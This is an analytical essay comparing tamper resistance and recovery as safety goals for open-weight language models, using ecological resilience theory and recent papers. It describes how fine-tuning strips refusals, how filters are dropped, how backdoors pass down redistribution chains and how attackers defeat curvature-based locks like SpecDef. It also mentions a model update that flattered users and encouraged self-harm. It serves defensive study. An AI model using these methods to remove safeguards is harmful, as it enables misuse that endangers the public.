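# Should the Safety of Open-Weight AI Models Aim to Resist Modification or to Recover From It?

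## What it means for a released model to resist change or to recover from it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. The weights are numbers, billions of them in a large language model, that determine which words the model produces in response to a text. Before release, developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. Anyone with the weights can then train the model further, which can weaken or remove the refusals, sometimes without the person intending it. Developers can try to build safeguards that survive such changes, or somebody can restore the safeguards after they are lost. Ecologists made a similar distinction decades ago between a forest that a storm barely alters and one that grows back after a storm flattens it, and they have disagreed since then about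 what to call these two properties.

### Weights, refusals and fine-tuning

An open-weight release includes less than an open-source one. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that most of the strongest downloadable models come without the data and training code used to build them. They also stress that a company can open a closed model at any time but cannot close one that people have already downloaded. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that develops open-weight models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones.

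A language model acquires most of its knowledge in a long first stage of training, when it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. It learns to refuse requests later, with far less training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) names the two standard methods for teaching refusals. In supervised fine-tuning, developers pair harmful requests with the answers they want, typically refusals, and adjust the weights until the model tends to produce those answers. In preference training, they compare several possible answers to the same request and adjust the weights to favour the better one. Neither method is designed to erase what the model learned in the first stage, so a model that declines to explain how to make a poison may well still contain the explanation.

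Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. At each step, the trainer measures how improbable the model makes the desired answers in a batch of examples, then adjusts the weights slightly to make those answers more probable. The procedure works the same way whatever the examples contain. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse certain requests, a law firm can use it to teach the style of a contract, and someone else can use it to teach the model to comply with the requests it was trained to refuse. A few harmful examples can be enough to degrade standard refusal training.

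Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of computer memory, so many people use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which needs less. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them, called an adapter. Suppose one layer of the model has a table of weights $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers. The trainer learns two thin tables, $B$ with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and $A$ with 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and runs the model with $W + BA$. The two thin tables hold 131,072 numbers in total, less than 1% of the number in $W$. The adapter's maker can share it as a small separate file for other people to attach to their own copies of the model, or add it permanently to the weights. An attached adapter is easy to remove, but removing it also removes everything useful the model gained from it.

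Companies that serve closed models usually add filters to the model's own refusals. These are separate programs that read each request and answer and block the dangerous ones. Users of the company's website can't access the filters, but someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can leave them out. This doesn't require retraining the model and takes hardly any skill. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes it as trivial. Casper and colleagues still think filters are worth releasing with a model, because well-meaning users may want them. When a user leaves the filters out, the only remaining safeguards are those in the weights.

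According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), open and closed models can both refuse harmful requests, but the refusals are much easier to remove from open ones. The report adds that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove them. Casper and colleagues go further, arguing that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make removing them harder. If they are right, resistance is a matter of degree, and anyone who claims that a model resists tampering needs to specify how much it withstands, measured in examples, training steps or money.

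### Two meanings of resilience

The ecological distinction between stability and resilience goes back to C. S. Holling's *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), written when ecologists mainly studied how populations behave near an equilibrium. Holling defined stability as a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance; the faster it returned and the less it fluctuated, the more stable it was. He defined resilience as a system's ability to absorb change and still keep the same relationships among its populations.

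One of his examples was the spruce budworm, an insect of the forests of eastern Canada. It was very rare between outbreaks, of which there had been six since the early 1700s, but during an outbreak it destroyed most of the mature balsam fir. Fir otherwise tends to crowd out spruce and birch, so the outbreaks kept those trees in the forest, and young fir grew back afterwards. By Holling's definitions this forest was both highly unstable and enormously resilient, and he thought the instability caused the resilience.

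He illustrated the difference between stability and resilience with a ball in a bowl. A ball displaced inside the bowl rolls back to the bottom, and stability concerns how it rolls back. If a slice is missing from the bowl's side, a ball pushed far enough goes out through the gap and does not return. Resilience depends on the size of the region from which the ball still returns, which ecologists call a basin of attraction, and on the height of the lowest point of the rim. Whether anything like a basin of attraction exists among the possible settings of a model's weights is a mathematical question.

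In *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996), Holling used "resilience" for both ideas. Engineering resilience covered resistance to disturbance near an equilibrium and the speed of return to it. Ecological resilience was the amount of disturbance a system can absorb before it changes into a different kind of system. What he had called stability in 1973 was now, roughly, one of two sorts of resilience. Calling the engineering sense "speed of return" and the ecological sense "basin width" avoids this confusion. A diagram in *Multiple resiliency metrics reveal complementary drivers of ecosystem persistence*, a study of kelp forests, similarly ties the width of the cup, or basin, to the likelihood of recovery and its steepness to the rate.

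Improving one can weaken the other. Holling described African grasslands where herds of wild animals grazed hard and then moved on, which preserved a mixture of productive grasses and deep-rooted ones that withstand drought. Ranchers replaced these bursts with steady, moderate grazing by cattle. The grass grew more steadily and yields rose, but the deep-rooted grasses declined, and woody shrubs could now take over after a drought that the old grassland would have survived.

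Researchers have agreed even less on how to classify resistance, the property of staying essentially unchanged. Grimm and Wissel (1997), in *Babel, or the ecological stability discussions*, collected 163 definitions of 70 concepts of stability. They called staying unchanged "constancy" and kept "resilience" for the return to a reference state. Walker, Holling and colleagues (2004), in *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems*, made resistance one component of resilience, alongside "latitude", their word for basin width. A glossary in Toju, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), *Microbiome assembly statistics toward ecosystem-scale insights, forecasting, and management*, lists resistance, speed of return and the capacity to absorb disturbance as three separate measures, which is the most useful arrangement for AI models. Looser usage persists in research on wildfire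 resilience. Fong and Halpern (2026), in *Geographic and thematic gaps in wildfire resilience research*, reviewed 1,563 papers and found that only 21.9% defined "resilience" and about 20% dealt with both resistance and recovery.

The reason to measure them separately shows up clearly in Metz, Farwig and colleagues (2026), *Biodiversity resilience in a tropical rainforest*. The team compared 62 plots in lowland Ecuador: 12 in use as pasture or cacao plantation, 33 that farmers had abandoned up to 38 years earlier, and 17 of old-growth forest as the reference. Resistance was the share of the old-growth value still present during farming. The return rate, $\lambda$, described how fast the remaining gap closed once farming stopped. If a share $R$ survives farming, the share after $t$ years on their type of curve is

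$$1-(1-R)\,e^{-\lambda t},$$

and the plot reaches 90% of the reference after $T=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{1-R}{0.1}$ years. A higher $R$ or a higher $\lambda$ shortens the wait.

For small animals in the leaf litter, cacao plantations kept 46% of the old-growth mix of species and pastures kept 29%, so cacao land had the higher resistance. But its return rate was about a quarter of the rate on pasture (0.002 a year against 0.008), and the predicted recovery time was 725 years for former cacao land and 258 for former pasture. After 30 years, cacao land was still ahead, at 50% against 43%. The predictions over centuries are very uncertain, but the pattern does not depend on the exact figures. A system with high resistance can look better for decades and still take much longer to recover, so a comparison of resistance and recovery needs to state the period it covers.

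### From forests to weights

A model's resistance is how little its safety changes under a given amount of tampering. Tampering here means any change to the weights or internal activations that weakens the safeguards, whether intended or not. A simple test is to compare the share of harmful requests the model answers before and after a fixed amount of fine-tuning. *Navigating the complexity of ecological stability* (Donohue, Hillebrand and colleagues, 2016) defines resistance in ecosystems similarly, as the ratio of a variable's value after a disturbance to its value before. Developers have to build resistance in before release, through their choice of training data or through hardening, which is training meant to make refusals survive later fine-tuning. Every downloaded copy then has whatever resistance they achieved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*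 treats tamper resistance as a key research goal for open-weight models.

Recovery is the return of safety after a loss. An abandoned pasture turns back into forest because seeds blow in and animals carry more, but a file of weights has no tendency to return to an earlier state. If a model's refusals return, somebody has restored them by further training or by editing the weights, which researchers call re-alignment. For a model, speed of return therefore means the examples, computing time or money that repair requires, together with any damage that remains at the end. Basin width is how far tampering can go before a stated amount of repair no longer restores the model's safety. A developer might find ways to make later repair easier, but someone who has the copy would still have to be willing to repair it.

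That last condition separates open models from closed ones more sharply than any property of the weights. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, and users didn't have to install anything. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading over 3 million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had shown the same faults, OpenAI could have published a better version, but the existing copies would have stayed as they were.

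Recovery also requires a reference state to return to. Grimm and Wissel list six things that any statement about stability should specify, including the reference state, the kind of disturbance and the time scale. Metz's team had old-growth forest nearby for comparison. For a model, the obvious candidate is the version that the developer released. Downloading it again restores its safety completely but loses everything the user gained by fine-tuning. Re-alignment is for people who want to keep the new skill and regain the old refusals. The model they want has never existed, so they have to decide what it should refuse. A hospital that has trained a model on toxicology may want fewer refusals about poisons than the developer chose, and its model would fail a test that counts every change from the original as damage.

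The length of the disturbance also matters. Donohue and colleagues distinguish a pulse, such as a chemical spill, from a press, which is a continuing change such as the loss of a species. A company that fine-tunes its model once and then repairs it has dealt with a pulse. An opponent who still has the weights can fine-tune the model again after every repair, which makes the disturbance a press. Quick recovery from a single round of fine-tuning is therefore no evidence that the model is safe against such an opponent.

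Resilience can also be undesirable. Walker and colleagues discuss lakes that settle into a murky, algae-filled state that is hard to reverse. A model without safeguards could in principle be similarly hard to change, so that an ordinary round of safety training fails to restore its refusals or restores them only briefly.

### Who changes the model, and who holds the copy

Which of these properties helps depends on the people involved. Four situations cover most of the cases:

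| Situation | Who changes the model | Who wants it safe | Who holds the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental damage | A user adapting it to an ordinary task | The same user | The same user |
| Deliberate removal | Someone who wants an unsafe model | The developer and the public | The person who removed the safeguards |
| Passed-on tampering | Somebody earlier in the chain of distribution | Often the later user, who may not know of the change | Every later user separately |
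| Fine-tuning on a provider's servers | A customer, through the provider's tools | The provider, and perhaps the customer | The provider |

Users can damage a model's safeguards by accident when they adapt it, and adaptability is one of the main attractions of open weights. Tse and colleagues list adaptation to languages with few speakers, regional needs and specialised professional work among the benefits, but warn that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can erode a model's refusals. A user whose model is damaged this way has the copy, a motive to repair it and usually access to the original, but probably doesn't know about the damage. Someone who fine-tunes a model to draft contracts, and finds that it drafts them well, has no reason to check whether it will now also explain how to make explosives.

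Almost all of this reverses when someone removes the safeguards deliberately. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models exist in versions fine-tuned to disable the safeguards, and that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Even a good repair method does nothing for these copies, because the people who could apply it don't want to. Resistance can at least make removal harder. Removal is already hard for the largest models, and Tse and colleagues argue that the computing power and expertise needed to run and fine-tune them confine this risk mainly to well-resourced actors.

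But only one person has to do the training that strips a model's safeguards. Once that person uploads the result, others can simply download it, which is the case of passed-on tampering. For those who want a stripped model, the upload cancels whatever resistance the developer built in. Others may believe that they have an ordinary version. Open models often pass through several rounds of modification and redistribution, frequently across borders, and Casper and colleagues note that any one contributor can introduce harmful behaviour, including a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. A well-meaning recipient who discovers the problem can repair the copy. The original developer can publish a corrected model, but as Tse and colleagues observe, the correction works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it. Whether a court, a regulator or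 a hosting site can make them do so depends on the law and the sites' own rules.

In the last situation, customers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's servers, which can also remove safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a test in which as few as ten adversarially designed examples, at a cost under $0.20, compromised the safety training through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The test covered GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, and Llama-2, an open one. Both are several generations old, so the price is weak evidence about present services, but the test shows that keeping the weights secret does not by itself protect a model's refusals. The paper concludes from it that limits on open release do not fix the more fundamental weakness.

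That conclusion holds for resistance but is much weaker for recovery. When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, the provider can inspect the examples before training, test the model afterwards, keep a filter running around it and delete it if necessary. The customer never has a copy. A hosted model and an open-weight model might lose their refusals after the same ten examples, but the provider could still end the harm from the hosted one in an afternoon.

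### The case for having both

*Safe AI Should be Resistant and Resilient in an Evolving World* (2026), a position paper by Sun, Wang and colleagues, makes the most direct argument for combining the two properties. An earlier version, *R2AI* (2025), sets out the reasoning at length. The paper argues that current safety methods react too late, because developers build a capable model, attach safeguards, and patch them when they fail. It also argues that attempts to design safe systems from the start fall short because nobody can foresee every danger. Drawing on Holling and later ecologists, it defines resistance as the capacity to withstand known threats, and resilience as the capacity to recover, adapt and improve after unforeseen ones.

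The proposed system has a fast component that screens requests and answers, and a slower one that reasons about difficult cases. A "safety wind tunnel" attacks both components and checks the results, and failures in real use supply material for new attacks and training. If the system still crosses a line it must never cross, a "reset-and-recover" step halts it and rebuilds a safe version using earlier versions that passed their checks.

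A short proof by induction supports the design. If the system is safe at some step, and an update procedure turns any safe system into another safe system, then every later system is safe. The proof is sound, but nearly all the difficulty lies in meeting the second assumption, for which the paper offers a design but no experiment.

The case for combining resistance and recovery is still persuasive for a system that one operator runs and updates. Resistance reduces the number of failures, and recovery deals with those that still happen. But a model with open weights has no single operator. Anyone who downloads a copy can change it without going through a safe update procedure. The developer cannot halt that copy and may not hear about its failures. The fast component is also partly a filter that the holder can leave switched off.

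The definitions also fit open-weight models poorly. Sun and colleagues assign known threats to resistance and unforeseen ones to recovery, but fine-tuning is a known threat to open-weight models, and enough of it may defeat any safeguard. Recovery would then be needed against a known threat, and they name nobody who could carry it out on a copy whose holder wants it unsafe. A company that runs its own copy of an open model could adopt the whole scheme, including the wind tunnel, but this would protect only its own users and leave every other copy unchanged.

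## Theoretical arguments about resistance and return

Whether a developer can have both resistance and recovery depends partly on whether they have the same source. In the simplest mathematical model of a system with two resting states, one number controls both resistance and recovery but doesn't affect the width of the basin. The model also helps show where the comparison between ecosystems and released weights fails.

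### A system with two resting states

Let $x$ measure how safe a system is, with a safe resting state at 1 and an unsafe one at −1, and let it move according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=k\,(x-x^3)+F.$$

The number $k$ is the strength of the system's internal pull, and $F$ is an outside push. Meyer (2015) uses this equation with $k=1$ in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology*, and Ludwig, Walker and Holling (1997) analyze a closely related one in *Sustainability, Stability, and Resilience*.

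Without a push, the right-hand side is zero at −1, 0 and 1. A state above 0 moves towards 1, and a state below 0 moves towards −1. A state exactly at 0 stays there, but the slightest disturbance moves it away. The safe basin is therefore everything above 0, and its edge is a distance of 1 from the safe state.

To find the speed of return, we can write $x=1+u$, where $u$ is a small displacement. The pull becomes $k(-2u-3u^2-u^3)$, which is close to $-2ku$. With $k=1$, the displacement decays at rate 2, as $e^{-2t}$, and halves every 0.35 units of time.

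Under a lasting push of −0.2, the state settles where $x-x^3=0.2$, at about 0.88, a drop of only 0.12. The push also moves the ridge at the edge of the basin from 0 to about 0.21, so the distance from the resting state to that edge falls from 1 to 0.67. Someone measuring only the change in $x$ would miss this loss of a third of the margin.

On the safe side, the internal pull $x-x^3$ is largest at $x=1/\sqrt3\approx0.577$, where it equals $2/(3\sqrt3)\approx0.385$. A stronger lasting push toward the unsafe side overcomes the pull everywhere there. The state then slides across 0 to the unsafe side and stays there after the push ends. Bringing it back takes either a lasting push of more than 0.385 in the other direction or a single shove back across 0.

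Tipping can be slow. A push of −0.4, just above the limit, takes about 17 units of time to carry the state past 0. Anyone who pushed for 10 units, stopped and watched the state return to 1 would wrongly conclude that the system could withstand a push of that strength. Ludwig and colleagues make a similar point with a loaded raft. As people add weight, the raft sinks gradually if the load hangs below it, but may flip suddenly, with little warning, if the load sits on top.

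Doubling $k$ changes some of these numbers and not others:

| | $k=1$ | $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of return after a small displacement | 2 | 4 |
| Shift under a lasting push of −0.2 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Lasting push that tips the system | 0.385 | 0.770 |
| Distance to the edge of the basin, without a push | 1 | 1 |

The system with $k=2$ resists more and returns faster, but a single shove of more than 1 still puts it in the unsafe basin. A faster return helps against repeated shoves. If a shove of −0.6 takes the state from 1 to 0.4, a second shove of the same size puts it in the unsafe basin unless the state has first climbed back to 0.6. That climb takes 0.54 units of time with $k=1$ and 0.27 with $k=2$.

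In this equation, resistance and speed of return rise together only because $k$ controls both. Meyer warns against assuming the same of real systems, and criticises Walker and colleagues for treating the steepness of a basin as a measure of resistance. The properties that keep vegetation from burning are different from those that make it grow back. Similarly, a training method that makes refusals hard to remove may not make them easier to restore, and could make restoring them harder.

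### Where the comparison with released weights fails

A file of weights that nobody is training corresponds to $k=0$. The equation becomes $dx/dt=F$, so the state moves while somebody pushes it and stays where it is when they stop, with no speed of return and no tipping point.

Training moves a model's weights towards values that make the training examples more probable. Among the same possible settings of the weights, a set of refusals therefore creates a basin around refusing, and a set of harmful answers creates one around complying. A claim about the width of a model's basin means little without a description of the training data, which the attacker chooses when deliberately removing safeguards.

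The attacker can also adapt. Meyer points out that a basin may extend far in one direction and end abruptly in another, and suggests measuring the shortest distance to the edge among the directions a disturbance might take. An ecologist can estimate which directions are likely for a storm, but an attacker looks for the one where the edge is closest, and a large model has billions of directions to search. If an attempt fails, the attacker loses only computing time, because they still have the original file and can try another method.

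Unlike neighbouring patches of forest, copies of a model also don't affect each other. If 1,000 people have downloaded a tampered model and one of them repairs their copy, 999 tampered copies remain.

The equation is still useful for keeping the quantities separate, and as a reminder that a small drop in safety under a mild push is weak evidence of what a harder push would do.

### Elasticity

The claim that weights have no tendency of their own to return to an earlier state appears to conflict with *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that language models are "elastic", meaning that further training tends to send them back towards the behaviour they acquired in pre-training, the first stage of their training. It won a best-paper award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

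Ji and colleagues start from the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives the next symbol a probability of 1/2, an efficient code can store that symbol in one bit; at a probability of 1/8, it takes three bits. In general, the code length is $-\log_2 p$, which training reduces. A model trained on several datasets can therefore be treated as one compressor for all of them. Because its capacity is limited, it achieves the shortest total code by compressing the largest dataset well. They compare this to a region that invests in its big city before its villages, where the pre-training data is the city and the alignment data, including the examples of refusals, is a village.

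To make this precise, they represent every possible response as a path through a branching tree, cut the tree off at a depth that grows with the size of the model, and compress what is left with a standard optimal code. Let $D_1$ be the pre-training data, $D_2$ the much smaller alignment data and $D_3$ a still smaller set of new examples. Write $m=|D_1|/|D_2|$ for the ratio of the first two sizes and $l=|D_3|/|D_2|$ for the relative size of the disturbance. For each dataset, $\gamma_i$ is a normalised measure of how well the model compresses it. The theorem states that when $m$ is very large and $l$ very small,

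$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(m\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad \frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}>0,\quad \frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}>0,$$

where $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". Ji and colleagues read this as follows: as the new data grows, the model gets worse at both older datasets, and it gets worse at the alignment data about $m$ times as fast. If pre-training used a million times as much data as alignment, the difference would be about a millionfold. They liken the two datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one.

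The proof does not support the direction of that change. Ji and colleagues define $\gamma_i$ as a constant minus the code length per symbol, so it goes up when compression improves, yet they interpret a rise as a deterioration. In deriving the result for $D_1$, they also drop a term as large as the answer. Let $X$ be the weight of one endpoint of the tree relative to the average endpoint. Keeping the term gives, to leading order,

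$$\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\approx-\frac{E[1/X]-1}{m^2},\qquad \frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}\approx\frac{E[1/X]-1}{m}.$$

The average of $1/X$ is above 1 whenever the weights vary, so $\gamma_1$ falls and $\gamma_2$ rises. Within the model, unrelated new data makes the pre-training text slightly harder to compress and the alignment data slightly easier, because mixing in more text evens out the overall distribution. The factor of $m$ remains, but it does not follow that alignment suffers most.

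Other assumptions limit the theorem even if its signs are corrected. It assumes that the weights in all three trees follow the same Pareto distribution, a heavy-tailed curve often used for incomes and city sizes. Ji and colleagues call this the main theoretical limitation. The theorem also treats the new data as statistically independent of the old, although an attacker's examples contradict the refusals. It compresses all three datasets together, as if the model had seen them in one mixed batch. But fine-tuning comes last and usually includes none of the earlier data, which is a simpler explanation of why a few examples can have such a large effect.

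The argument therefore depends mostly on the experiments. In one set, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models and saved each at three points during training. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers, and later versions on earlier versions' answers, and compared the training losses. The loss was lower when the later version learned from the earlier one in all 27 comparisons, across three datasets. Some of the gaps are large, such as 0.167 against 0.235, and others are negligible, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The test is indirect because loss depends partly on how predictable the target answers are, so a lower loss need not mean that the model changes more easily in that direction. Also, none of the saved versions was the pre-trained model.

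A second set of experiments is more convincing. The team trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 "positive" examples, which were either favourable film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 "negative" ones. Models with more positive training started with better scores, dropped faster and ended up worse. Their lower final scores need an explanation like elasticity. A model that starts higher has further to fall, so a faster drop is unsurprising, but if every model were sliding towards the same low level, those with more positive training should stay slightly ahead throughout. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models, among versions of Qwen with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pre-training.

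None of these models returned to its earlier behaviour without further training on opposing examples, so the results are compatible with $k=0$ for a model that is not being trained. Ji and colleagues' formal definition of elasticity requires only that a simple operation with a small dataset can restore the old behaviour. In an open-weight model, the old behaviour dates from before the model learned to refuse, so the state that returns most readily may be the unsafe one. Ji and colleagues mention cleaning the pre-training data as an effective way to change this but consider it too expensive.

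The effect is not specific to safety, however. Ji and colleagues saw elasticity again when they reversed the order on film reviews, training models on negative examples first and positive ones second. Tampering is also late and shallow training, so a repairer might be able to undo it with little training, for the same reason that the attacker could undo the refusals.

Later work has found that reversing a model's training does not fully erase its effects. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a model on positive film reviews, reversed the training until its score returned to the starting level, and then measured the probability it still assigned to the original reviews. The untouched model's average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) was −3.000. After reversal, the average was −2.893 for a model with 128 steps of initial training,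 or about 11% more probability per token than in the untouched model, and −2.874 for one with 1,024 steps. Models with longer initial training also regained the positive behaviour faster. If refusals work the same way, restoring safeguards that seem completely gone may take less training than building them in an untrained model. Film reviews are a much easier target than refusals, though, and the experiments on repair test this possibility more directly.

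*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends elasticity to individual training examples. It links the strongest pull backwards to examples with high gradients, where the model's predictions differ most from the answers it is being trained to give. Someone fine-tuning a model for an ordinary purpose could screen for these damaging examples in advance, but an attacker could use the same ranking to select them.

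### Slowing the attacker's training

Elasticity concerns the state a model reaches through training. Another line of theory concerns how long that training takes, and whether a developer can make it too slow to be worth attempting.

In the equation with two resting states, this amounts to adding friction. If $dx/dt$ equals $\frac{1}{c}\left[k(x-x^3)+F\right]$ with a large $c$, everything takes $c$ times as long, including repair. The basin is no wider, and the push needed to tip the system is still 0.385 for $k=1$, but a push of −0.4 now takes $17c$ units of time to tip it.

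In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) create this friction by increasing the curvature of the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Each training step moves the weights downhill by an amount that depends on the learning rate. Where the loss curves sharply, too large a step overshoots the bottom and lands higher up on the other side, and the next step overshoots by more. Suppose the curvature is 1 in every direction and the learning rate is 0.1. Each step closes 10% of the remaining distance to the bottom, so 22 steps close 90% of the original distance. If the curvature in one direction rises to 10,000, the learning rate has to stay below 0.0002 to keep the overshoots from growing, and the same progress in the other directions takes more than 11,000 steps. Very small updates can also be lost to rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

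The worst case is not quite representative, since high curvature slows better training methods less. For the best possible method of this type on a bowl-shaped loss, the number of steps guaranteed to be enough grows with the square root of the curvature, so a 10,000-fold increase in curvature multiplies that number by 100. Rosati and colleagues also considered trapping the attacker in a bad local minimum or starting the model further from any harmful version, but concluded that neither is practical.

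Their method, SpecDef, raises the curvature without changing the model's answers. For example, a model that multiplies its input by 3 gives the same output if it multiplies by 30,000 and then by 1/10,000, but a small change to the second number now alters the output 30,000 times as much as the same change to the original 3 would. To do this to a whole layer, SpecDef splits the layer's table of weights into components, each with a strength called a singular value, multiplies the largest of these values by a factor $\alpha$, and inserts a new layer that cancels the change. Preparing ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model takes under 15 seconds. Rosati and colleagues prove that a layer's largest singular value sets a lower bound on the curvature, provided that the neighbouring layers are suitably aligned with it.

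SpecDef was tested on a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had undergone unlearning, a procedure meant to remove knowledge of dangerous biology. Without the defence, further training brought the model's score on a test of that knowledge back to 60% within 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With $\alpha=10{,}000$, every run broke the model after about 10 steps, leaving its score near 20%. Some runs that trained the model on harmful requests still succeeded at this setting, and breaking all of them took $\alpha=1{,}000{,}000$.

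An attacker who knows about SpecDef can defeat it. The crudest way, as Rosati and colleagues acknowledge, is to multiply each altered layer by its cancelling layer, merging the pair into one ordinary layer. Because a developer might find a way to disguise the pairs, Rosati and colleagues also prove a more general result. If $M$ is the largest singular value in a network of $n$ layers, an attacker can bring it down to $M^{1/j}$ by inserting at most $(j-1)n$ extra layers. With $j = 3$, for example, a factor of a million becomes three factors of 100. So each time the developer multiplies $\alpha$ by a fixed amount, the attacker only has to add a fixed number of layers.

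The experiments support this. When the team altered one layer, one extra layer undid $\alpha=10^5$, two undid $10^6$ and three undid $10^9$. They also altered every layer of a small 360-million-parameter model, whose refusals normally disappear within 10 training steps. At $\alpha=10^7$ the attacker needed a model ten times larger. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds, increases that would burden a hobbyist but barely affect a laboratory.

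Rosati and colleagues also argue that, under standard assumptions about how networks are built, a developer can raise the curvature without limit only through the weight matrices. If so, the result covers every defence that works by slowing convergence. Locks built on another principle would need their own analysis. For instance, *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, by Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, starts from distillation, which trains one model to imitate another.

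Rosati and colleagues recommend slowing convergence in what they call the safety regime, where nobody is trying to defeat the defence, but rule it out as a guarantee in the security regime, where somebody is. Even against accidental damage, the method has a drawback, because SpecDef blocks all training, whatever the examples contain. A law firm could not accidentally damage the model's refusals by fine-tuning it, but it could not teach the model its contracts either. Nor could anyone train away a fault found after release without first removing the lock. The earlier workshop paper by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, presents this global lock as the purpose of the method and compares it to digital rights management, the copy protection on films and music. Many countries forbid people to circumvent that protection, so the comparison implies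 that the lock would also depend partly on law.

### Measuring resistance and recovery

Resistance needs a measure that covers the whole course of an attack. A model that stays safe for 400 steps and then fails is harder to strip than one that fails after 50, but a test at step 500 would give them the same result. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, propose the tamper resistance integral,

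$$\text{TRI}=\int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\times\text{Capability}(t)\,dt,$$

where $t$ counts the attacker's training steps. In their tests, safety is the share of questions about dangerous biology that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average score on three general tests. They trained each model for 500 steps and tested it every 100. The published scores amount to the average of the product over the attack.

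Multiplying safety by capability gives a low score to a model that becomes safe by becoming useless. A model with safety 0.9 and capability 0.1 has the same average as one with 0.5 on both, but its product is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the other. The model defended with TAR, a hardening method that simulates attacks during training, had an average safety of 0.917 and an average capability of 0.144, and came last of eleven models with a score of 0.145. That level of safety means it got only about 8% of the biology questions right. Guessing on a four-option test would get 25%, so the model was probably failing to give usable answers at all.

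Smaller differences in the ranking mean little. A version of Llama 3 hardened by latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activations while it learns, scored 0.321, and an undefended Llama 3.1 scored 0.316. Changing the number of examples per training step from 8 to 4 moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, over four times the gap between the two models. Phi-3-Mini, which has no special defence, scored highest at 0.358. The integral is higher for models that knew little about dangerous biology before the attack, so it mixes the starting level of safety with resistance to change. Dividing each safety reading by the model's reading before the attack would separate the two.

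Researchers also disagree about how to score a model that loses its capabilities under attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed count this as a failure of the defence, while Rosati and colleagues count it as a success. Each choice suits a different threat. A broken model gives nothing to someone seeking a weapon recipe, as the developer intends, but it is also useless to someone adapting it to an ordinary task. Reporting safety and capability separately alongside the integral lets readers apply whichever standard fits. Readers also need the result for the attacker's best settings, because an average over several attacks understates what a persistent attacker can do.

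Recovery takes two numbers to measure. Let $a(n)$ be the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers, after repair with $n$ examples, and let $a_{\text{ref}}$ be the rate in the reference state. For a tolerance $\delta$ and a budget of $N$ examples, define

$$n_\delta=\min\{n: a(n)-a_{\text{ref}}\le\delta\},\qquad g_N=a(N)-a_{\text{ref}}.$$

Recovery can be measured by the number of examples needed to come within a set tolerance of the reference rate, and by the gap that remains when the budget runs out. Suppose the reference rate is 2% and tampering has raised it to 80%. One method brings it down to 10% with 100 examples and then makes no further progress. Another takes 600 examples to reach 10% and 1,000 to reach 3%. If the tolerance is 8 percentage points, the first method needs only one-sixth as many examples as the second, but if the tolerance is 2 points,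 the first method never succeeds.

A single reading can mislead here too, because Dahlgren and Muhamed found that safety sometimes rose again temporarily in the middle of an attack. A low rate should therefore count as recovery only if it persists at later checks. A model that refuses everything would also pass, with a gap below zero, so the evaluator has to check how often the repaired model refuses harmless requests and how much of its new skill it has kept. If an attacker can tamper with the model again, the repaired model's resistance matters as much as the repair.

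Basin width is then the largest amount of tampering, in training steps or examples, that leaves $n_\delta$ within the budget. These figures describe a single copy, so the total benefit of a repair method also depends on how many people with the damaged model apply it.

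## Attack experiments on models trained to keep their refusals

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make a model's refusals harder to remove, and most of these methods did well in their original experiments. When other researchers attacked the protected models for longer, or with different settings, they removed the refusals in nearly every case. The methods may still help users who weaken a model's refusals by accident, because accidental damage is usually milder than an attack.

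### Four ways to harden a model

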